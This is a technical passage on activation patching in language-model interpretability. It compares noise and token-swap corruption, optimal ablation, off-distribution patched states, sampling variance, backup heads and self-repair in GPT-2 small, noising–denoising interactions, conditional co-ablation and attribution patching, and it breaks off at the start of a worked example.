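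The two methods also leave the network in different states. The right name had a probability of 0.48 on clean prompts, 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after a swap. Noise leaves the network without a clear answer, whereas a swap gives it good evidence for the wrong one. A component that helps restore the right answer when there is no clear answer does not necessarily reverse a definite wrong one, so the methods would still disagree somewhat even if noise caused no other disruption.

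They recommend swapping tokens and using noise only when no similar words of equal length exist. They also recommend corrupting different words in turn. Both recommendations still look sound, although the experiments covered only denoising and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### The strength of the noise

Researchers who use noise have to choose its amplitude. Méloux and colleagues ran the circuit search in GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5, and compared the resulting circuits. The most notable effect was in the coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index, which is the standard deviation of the overlap between pairs of circuits divided by its mean. It peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2.

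A high coefficient means that the overlap between circuits varies widely from pair to pair, relative to its mean. The coefficient can rise because the overlaps spread out or because their mean falls. For example, overlaps with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.08 have a coefficient of 0.1, and halving the mean alone doubles the coefficient. The peak therefore suggests a problem near 0.2, but it doesn't show by itself that circuits overlap least there.

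A plausible explanation is that intermediate noise may leave a word recognisable in one draw but not in another. Very weak noise barely disturbs the prompt, and very strong noise wipes out the affected words, so repeated draws should have similar effects at both extremes. The experiment did not test this explanation. The amplitude of 0.2 also does not transfer directly to other models, because the same amplitude disturbs a model with smaller embeddings more. Zhang and Nanda's rule of three standard deviations does adjust for this difference in embedding size.

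Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes. If a component matters at both 0.1 and 1, its importance does not depend on one setting.

### Optimal replacement

The large effect of replacing a component's output with zero in the first table may come partly from losing the information that the component supplied and partly from damage caused by the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first part *deletion* and the second *spoofing*. Spoofing occurs when the new value makes the rest of the network treat the prompt as a different prompt, or when it conflicts with the other activations so badly that later layers produce nonsense.

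They propose replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the patched and the original output

The loss here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. There is no formula for the constant, so gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, starts from the mean and adjusts it step by step.

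Replacing a component's value with a constant, such as zero or the mean, removes all the information it carries about the prompt. So does replacing it with a value resampled from an independent prompt. None of these replacements can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement's average loss is a weighted average of the losses of the constants it can take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above the minimum must therefore be spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information.

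Suppose the loss for head H is the squared change in the score, and both answers are equally common. Replacing the head's output with a constant of 5 changes the score by 1 on every prompt, for a loss of 1. Replacing it with zero changes the score by 6 on half the prompts and 4 on the others, for a loss of (36 + 16) / 2 = 26. Resampling changes the score by 0 half the time and by 2 half the time, for a loss of 2. Deletion accounts for 1 of the loss in every case, and spoofing accounts for the other 25 with zero and the other 1 with resampling.

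Li and Janson measured the real figures for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task:

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this replacement's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with the corrupted-prompt replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

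For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the loss from zeroing comes from the zero itself rather than from the missing information. The rank correlation measures how closely two replacements agree on which components matter most, with 1 for identical rankings. Optimal replacement gives the ranking closest to that from the corrupted prompt, which here is a copy of the prompt with random distinct names. It also has the advantage of not requiring a matched prompt, since many behaviours have no natural one.

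Li and Janson made the same comparison for circuits, using the best circuits that a search found for each replacement. With 1,000 edges kept, the optimal constants gave 32% less loss than the corrupted prompt, 62% less than the mean and 88% less than resampling. The hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues also compared much better under optimal constants, where the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss. With the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less loss than the hand-built one. Li and Janson treat this as evidence for their method, because the hand-built circuit was the result of careful study. But it's also possible that fitted constants help weak circuits more than strong ones, which would narrow the gap between any two circuits.

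One factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. The constant was fitted so that the network would do as well as possible with the layer restored. On prompts not used in the fitting, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, where little seemed to happen, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant, so the contrast between layers became sharper. The lower values are more convincing than the higher peak, because the fitting favours high recovery.

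The loss under optimal replacement is never negative, so it cannot be used to tell whether a component supports or opposes the right answer. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant might activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. If a component always carries strong, specific information, there may be no neutral constant, and some spoofing would then remain. The loss is best read as a lower limit on the damage from removing a component's information with a fixed value.

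### States that the network never reaches by itself

Swapping tokens gives two natural prompts, but the patched run still combines one component's activation from one prompt with everything else from the other. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations eventually leave the range of natural activations.

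The simplest case has two neurons. Suppose their natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Patching is certain to stay within the natural activations only if they fill a box aligned with the neurons' axes, where every combination of values is natural.

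Grant and colleagues also measured how far patched activations are from natural ones in three methods that researchers use. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. The third, *distributed alignment search*, learns which directions in the activation encode a variable and swaps only those. In all three, the distance between patched and natural activations was greater than the baseline distance between natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

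Some departures from natural activations are harmless, depending on the claim being tested. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing downstream, even if that pair of values never occurs naturally. The same change can still undermine a claim about either neuron alone.

A small network shows how a departure can mislead. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. Grant and colleagues took the average class-A activation minus the average class-B activation and added this difference to both class-B activations:

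| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches turn B into A, but the first does so only through unit 3, a pathway the network never uses on natural inputs. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the added difference is what makes the network choose A. The last row, which uses the same weights, shows that mean replacement can also mislead. The average of two class-A activations is not in class A, because it is too weak to switch on either of the units that normally detect the class.

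The damage can also appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, a patched activation produces A when an additional context input is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. On natural inputs, the network never produces C when the context input is below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would find nothing wrong, and more tests in that range would make them more confident in a wrong conclusion.

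Li and Janson object to treating every departure from natural activations as an error. A neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any patch creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They would count a departure as an error only if it disrupts the computation in later layers. They would also count a natural value as an error if it makes the network behave as if it had been given another prompt. Grant and colleagues largely agree that some departures are harmless, since they also accept those that don't affect later layers.

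Grant and colleagues test a remedy for distributed alignment search. As the method learns which directions to swap, they penalize the distance between each patched activation and the average natural activation with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, using this penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to the usual training objective reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

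This solution is partial because it requires natural activations labelled with the right values and penalises harmless departures along with harmful ones. A small distance also does not rule out a hidden pathway. The method does not directly help a researcher who patches a whole head from another prompt. In that case, it is useful to report how far patched activations lie from natural ones, check whether any normally silent unit becomes active, and repeat the test in varied contexts, because a standard error would not reveal the problems these checks can find.

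### How many replacement values to draw

When the replacement is random, as with resampling or noise, a researcher can test each prompt with several draws. Whether this is worth the computation depends on how much the effect varies between prompts and between draws for the same prompt.

Let the measured effect for prompt i and draw j be

effect(i, j) = θ + p(i) + e(i, j)

where θ is the average effect, p(i) is how far prompt i's own average lies from θ, and e(i, j) is the remaining variation from the draw. Let B be the variance of p, or the variance between prompts, and W the variance of e, or the variance within a prompt. Averaging m independent draws reduces the second part to W/m but leaves the first untouched, because every draw for a prompt shares the same p(i). The average for one prompt therefore has variance B + W/m. Averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n:

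variance of the mean = B/n + W/(nm)

The standard error is the square root. With B = 0.25 and W = 1, three designs compare as follows:

| Prompts (n) | Draws per prompt (m) | Patched runs | B/n | W/(nm) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 | 0.035 |

Taking ten draws per prompt nearly halves the standard error. Using the same 1,000 patched runs on new prompts reduces it by more than two thirds, because new prompts shrink both terms of the variance. With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.05, the square root of 0.0025, no matter how many draws are taken per prompt.

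Several draws per prompt make sense when prompts are scarce or slow to prepare. If preparing a new prompt takes as long as c patched runs, the best number of draws per prompt is √(cW/B). With the variances above, this is ten when preparing a prompt takes as long as 25 runs, for instance because someone has to write matched pairs by hand. When a program generates prompts from templates, c is close to zero and one draw is enough.

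A pilot with a few prompts and at least two draws per prompt is still useful, because one draw per prompt can't separate B from W. The variance among draws for the same prompt, averaged over prompts, estimates W. The variance among the prompts' averages estimates B + W/m, so subtracting the estimated W/m gives an estimate of B.

The second design produces 1,000 effects, but they are not independent, because each prompt contributes ten of them. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(1.25/1,000), or 0.035, when the correct value is 0.059. The correct calculation averages the ten draws for each prompt and then computes the standard error from the 100 averages. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole prompts, with all their draws.

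The formula also requires new draws for each prompt, since the standard error doesn't include any shift caused by a shared replacement. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts receive the activation of one random donor prompt, and 0.2 of the variance W comes from differences between donors. The true standard error is then about 0.45, but the ordinary calculation would give 0.03. Repeating the experiment with a few other donors would reveal the problem.

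### Averaging over draws and over types

Researchers who attribute a network's output to parts of its input faced the same difficulty earlier. *Integrated gradients*, a common method for images, compares an input with a baseline such as a black image. It scores each pixel by multiplying the pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight path between the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much it matters to the output.

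*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes *expected gradients*, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. The averaged scores add up to the network's output on the image minus its average output over the baselines. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extends the idea to other scoring methods by averaging their scores over a stated distribution of baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) distinguishes scores for a single baseline from scores for a random baseline, which it defines as averages over a named distribution.

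In all three, the distribution is part of the definition. A sample of 100 baselines from the training data estimates the average over all the training data, and 1,000 baselines estimate the same average more precisely. The variance formula describes this case.

The choice of distribution is still disputed. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects that expected gradients weights all baselines equally, even those irrelevant to the image, and that this makes the scores unstable. It instead weights baselines by how well they suit each input. This may well give more useful scores, but it also changes the average being estimated, so any gain in stability is not purely a reduction in noise. *FRInGe* (2026), a related proposal, cites Sturmfels and colleagues as showing that different baselines encode different notions of what it means for a feature to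 be missing.

This is why averaging over types of replacement is a mistake. In the first table, replacing head H's output with zero gave an effect of 6, and replacing it with the mean gave 1. The average of these effects, 3.5, is the expected effect of choosing between the two replacements at random, which people rarely want to know. Using more prompts would only make the estimate of 3.5 more precise. Averaging can also hide differences between heads. A head that outputs 3.5 when "Mary" is right and −3.5 when "John" is right has a mean output of zero, so both replacements give it an effect of 3.5. Its average would equal H's, although the two heads behave quite differently.

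The difference between replacement types can be the most informative result. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of prompts, replacing the same component's activation either with zero or with the activation from a donor prompt that had a similar score. The first feed-forward block ranked ninth of 24 components by zeroing, but first by the paper's method, which builds on the swaps. Wrong content from this block did more harm than no content, as swapping its output did 2.3 times as much damage as zeroing it, measured by the average squared change in the score. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in an activation from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

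Using a donor prompt that shares the subject or the kind of fact with the original prompt narrows what the swap tests further. When the donor asked for the same kind of fact about a different subject, the damage from swapping the first block fell from 0.214 to 0.081, on a scale where 1 is the typical squared difference between two unrelated prompts. When the donor asked for a different kind of fact about the same subject, the damage was still 0.172. The block therefore seems to carry mainly the kind of fact requested. The pattern reversed in the attention layer indexed as 9, where sharing the subject lowered the damage from 0.067 to 0.014. Pooling the results across donor types would have obscured this difference between the block and the attention layer.

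Results for each replacement type should go in separate columns, with their own standard errors. If all the types use the same prompts, the difference between two of them should also have a confidence interval, calculated from the difference on each prompt. Guo and colleagues do this with a bootstrap that keeps the original, swapped and zeroed scores for each pair together. Prompts that are sensitive to one replacement are often sensitive to the other, so an interval calculated without accounting for this would usually be too wide.

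## Backup attention heads and effects that depend on other components

Three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues patched all three at once to check that they had not missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still patched, they measured each remaining head's direct effect on the output, excluding effects that pass through other heads. Some of these heads now copied the right name to the output. The team called the eight with the largest direct effects *backup name movers*.

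In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the redundancy by setting heads' outputs to zero, first one at a time and then together. The intact model scored 2.57 on the paper's prompts.

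| Heads patched | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of patching them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does about twice the damage that the single-head effects predict. Removing random sets of the same size caused no such excess. A researcher who tested the 11 heads only one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

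### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied it by removing whole layers on a set of factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in single heads on ordinary training text. They measured how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit, then replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text and measured how much that logit dropped. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

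Researchers found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. This variation rules out a fixed correction, such as assuming that later layers always restore 70% of the lost effect.

Some of the repair in the name task comes from two heads in GPT-2 small, the *negative name movers*, which normally lower the logit of the right name, the one that the name movers promote. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress the right name less, so it recovers some of its lead. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them. Rushing and Nanda describe a similar process in feed-forward blocks, where a few neurons usually cancel part of a head's output but cancel less of it when the head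 is patched.

Another part of the repair occurs even if no other head or neuron responds. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides its final activation by a measure of that activation's size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. Removing the head changes the logit to (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

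The replacement value also affects the rescaling. On the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M contributed most, replacing the head's output with zero caused amplification in every case, compared with 98.75% of cases for the mean and 90.66% for a resampled value.

Nobody has established why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors robustness, but they did not test this. Rushing and Nanda still call the cause a mystery.

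### The interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Backup heads are one reason why noising and denoising give different answers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference. Let a be the clean prompt, a' the corrupted prompt, and M the component. Four runs are involved:

- Y(a) is the score of the clean run.
- Y(a') is the score of the corrupted run.
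- Y(a, M(a')) is the score of the clean prompt when M has its corrupted activation, which is the noising run.
- Y(a', M(a)) is the score of the corrupted prompt when M has its clean activation, which is the denoising run.

The noising effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), and the denoising effect is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). Subtracting the second from the first gives the *interaction*:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

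The four scores for the invented head H from the start of this report were 3.0, −3.0, 2.0 and −1.5. The interaction is 3.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 − 3.0 = −0.5, which is H's noising effect of 1.0 minus its denoising effect of 1.5.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*, because everything that bypasses the component stays at its corrupted value. Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction. A positive interaction means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt, and a negative interaction means it has a smaller one.

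Which effect counts as "pure" is partly a matter of convention. INT stays the same if the two prompts are swapped, so one could equally start from the noising effect and treat the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction. The terminology also conflicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use *natural indirect effect* for the noising quantity, but note that Judea Pearl, who introduced the term, defined it as the denoising one. Stating which run was patched is safer than relying on the name.

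Such interactions are hard to avoid in transformers. Each component adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which also contains the outputs of earlier layers and neighbouring heads. Patching one component changes only its own contribution, but later layers then process the whole total nonlinearly.

### Two small circuits

Suppose that a network outputs 1 when it has enough information about the right name and 0 otherwise, and that two heads, A and B, can supply it. In one circuit, either head is enough. In the other, the output needs both. Patching head A gives:

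| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, Y(a') | 0 | 0 |
| Noising run, Y(a, M(a')) | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising run, Y(a', M(a)) | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 |
| INT | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

Each direction misses head A in one of the circuits, as Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out. Averaging the two directions doesn't solve this, because it gives 0.5 for both circuits. The sign of the interaction distinguishes the two circuits.

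### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on five tasks and compared the rankings. They patched each head exactly instead of using gradients.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
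| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The low correlations exaggerate the practical problem somewhat. On the name task with new names, more than 90 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have denoising effects within 0.01 of zero, so their order means little, yet it counts in the correlation as much as the order of the leading heads. The effects of individual heads are better evidence. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head labelled by its layer and its number within the layer:

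| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
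| 8.6 | Steers attention away from it | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising badly underrates the name movers, the three heads that produce the answer. It makes one of them, 9.6, look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. Denoising ranks the name movers first, second and third, but it misses nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. The circuit has nine such heads, counting the ones that feed information to the detectors. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, compared with only 5.5 for denoising.

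The corrupted prompt explains much of this pattern. It contains three unrelated names, so neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in it. Restoring head 9.9 supplies "Mary" to a run that has no other source for it, and the score jumps. When head 5.5 is restored instead, the run gains only a signal about which name was repeated, which is useless because later heads have no "Mary" to copy.

### Why the interaction grows with distance

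Let m be a head's output and b everything that reaches the later layers by another route. Suppose the score is m + b + 0.5mb, and both m and b are 0 on the corrupted prompt. The 0.5mb term makes the effect of m depend on b.

| Values on the clean prompt | Clean run | Denoising run | Noising run | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, b = 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| m = 2, b = 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling both distances quadruples the interaction, while the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs grows only 2.4-fold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

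INT = δM · H̄ · δB

δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the average curvature of the score over the region between the four runs, that is, how much the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. In the example, it is 0.5. If the score is linear in the region, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however far apart the prompts are.

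The formula also limits how large an interaction can be. Prompts that differ by one word usually produce similar activations, so any interaction between them is usually small. Prompts with very different activations can produce a large interaction, but the curvature may be small or may cancel out. To test this, the team moved the patched activation of six heads in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula suggests when only δM changes.

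Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this result to explain why Vig and colleagues found almost additive effects for gender bias, where the prompts differ by a single word. This explanation is plausible, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.603 on a gender-bias task, so small edits do not always produce matching rankings.

Interactions are rare in some of the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Of the 129 compiled programs tested, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or input. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being tested on the problem that backup heads create.

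Choosing prompts that are as similar as possible would hide part of the mechanism on the name task. With swapped names, noising and denoising largely agree, but noising leaves all four of the circuit's *induction heads* out of the top 26. One of them, 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names. A name still repeats after the swap, so patching presumably leaves much of the repetition signal in place.

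### What more prompts can and cannot fix

The interaction for head 9.9 is −2.28, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.07 from 1,000 prompt pairs. Using 100,000 pairs would narrow the interval to about ±0.007, but the interaction would still be about −2.28. The estimates of the noising and denoising effects would also become more precise, but would stay near 0.29 and 2.58, respectively. These effects differ because they measure different things about the head, not because of sampling noise, so "the effect of 9.9" is ambiguous without specifying noising or denoising.

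More prompts do help to measure the interaction itself. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its mean, so a few prompts could easily be misleading. A researcher who applies both noising and denoising to the same prompts already has all four scores in the formula. Using both adds one patched run per head and prompt, and calculating INT separately for each prompt gives the standard error.

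Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against trying to eliminate the interaction. They treat it as a diagnostic that shows when a conclusion depends on the state of other components. Three patterns stand out in the name task:

- A head with a large denoising effect and a negative interaction has a function that other heads can partly cover, as with the name movers.
- A head with a denoising effect near zero and a positive interaction works only in the right context, as with the heads that detect repetition.
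- A head with a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction does harm, but less harm when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt.

These readings are hypotheses to test, because one number summarises a head's relations with the whole network and can be misleading. For example, patching the name movers changes the effects of backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 by no more than 0.02, although these heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, which would suggest a larger increase. The same patching raises the effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24.

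The negative name mover 10.7 changes from −1.25 to 0.27, a larger change than in any of the eight backups. This fits the explanation in *Copy Suppression*. The mismatch with the original labels may come partly from how the effects were measured. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the output, while these figures also include effects through later heads.

The diagnostic was also unusually easy to interpret for this circuit, because years of work had already established what most of the heads do, and heads with similar roles had similar interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that other models and tasks may not show such clear groups.

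### Testing groups of components

Finding which components compensate for each other requires patching them together. For two components, the *cross-interaction* is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate noising effects. A positive value means that each component has a larger effect when the other is also patched. Its sign is therefore opposite to that of INT. For example, when either of two heads is enough on its own, the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, while INT for each head is −1.

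Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a redundancy in GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit by patching pairs of feed-forward blocks. Patching block 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and patching block 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Patching both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Earlier work had described the early blocks as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that block 2 does not rely on block 1. In a pure chain, patching two linked blocks together would do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. But patching blocks 2 and 3, which the earlier work described as linked, lowered the score by 0.134 more than the sum.

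Cross-interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. On the name task, patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The same was true of 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts do not explain it. The 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when patched alone, and the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52:

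4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. The outside heads help when the circuit is working, but once it is patched, they push the model towards the wrong name. The intact model scores about 3.6 on prompts of this kind, so patching every head leaves it roughly indifferent between the names, and patching only the circuit leaves it favouring the wrong one. Faithfulness tests patch everything outside a circuit, so the measured result includes all the interactions among the patched components as well as their separate effects.

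Testing every possible group of heads soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Testing every pair on 1,000 prompts takes more than ten million runs. The 26 heads in the circuit alone have 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their circuit was *complete*, meaning that it keeps matching the full model when the same heads are patched in both. They could test only a sample of the subsets of heads. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small discrepancies, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the discrepancy found sets where it reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. Random sampling had missed these sets, and a narrow confidence interval around its average would not have revealed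 them.

### Conditional co-ablation

Searching for backups is much cheaper if the researcher already knows which heads they might replace. *Ablation* is the common term for patching that is meant to remove a component. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ranks heads by how much their effect grows after a chosen group has been removed:

1. Run the clean prompt.
2. Patch each candidate head by itself and record the change in the output.
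3. Patch the chosen group, here the three name movers, and record the new output.
4. Keep the group patched, patch each candidate as well, and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its clean probability. A dormant backup scores high because its effect is small in step 2 and large in step 4, while a head with equal effects in both steps scores zero.

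With 141 candidates, this takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the clean run. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and still miss effects that appear only when several name movers are removed. The change in a candidate's effect between steps 2 and 4 combines its interactions with every subset of the removed group but can't separate them.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. Their measure, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. They repeated the test with four replacement rules:

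| Replacement | Patching each head alone | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian noise matched to the head's mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage holds under every rule. For the two random replacements, the team drew one value per head and used it both with and without the name movers. Reusing the value prevents a spurious difference between the two conditions, but each head's score still depends on a single draw.

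Two controls support this interpretation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for ones whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. Conditioning on the 16 best matches gave an average of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model. Holding the normalisation factors at their clean values raised the result with zero replacement from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not produce the backup signal here.

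The score of 0.941 is uncertain because there are only eight known backups to find. It varied by only 0.004 across four sets of prompts, but a bootstrap gives an interval of 0.885 to 0.986. Despite the high score, the top eight candidates include only four of the known backups, and the top 20 include about six. Some of the other candidates may be real backups that Wang and colleagues did not label.

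Simpler scores do about as well at finding the labelled heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks the name movers' activity, without any patching, gives 0.93. Ranking them by how much their direct contribution to the right name grows gives 0.971, though this resembles how Wang and colleagues chose the backups.

The team also removed the top eight candidates along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. The scores differed by 0.99 on average, a modest improvement over the 1.24 for eight random heads.

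Evidence from other settings is weaker. The team measured how much each head contributed to repair on new prompts, using four kinds of removed group with three prompt templates each. The correlation with the method's ranking was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The method also depends on choosing the right group to remove. A group of just one name mover reached 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced the result to 0.74.

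## Errors from gradient approximations

Testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, so exact patching was practical for the experiments on backup heads. It becomes impractical with larger models and smaller components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each pair would need its own run on every prompt.

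*Attribution patching* avoids the separate runs by assuming that the score responds to each activation along a straight line. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed it as a quick way to decide which components deserve an exact test. It uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes:

estimated change = gradient × (new activation − original activation)

An activation usually has many numbers, so the formula multiplies them one by one and adds up the products. Both activations come from ordinary runs of the clean and corrupted prompts. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, then supplies the gradients for every component at once. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two runs, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four, however many components there are. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about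 30,000-fold for covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Nanda used gradients from the corrupted run, which estimate the result of denoising, while Kramár and colleagues used gradients from the clean run, which estimate the result of noising. Their estimates for the same head can therefore differ even where the approximation is good.

### A worked example

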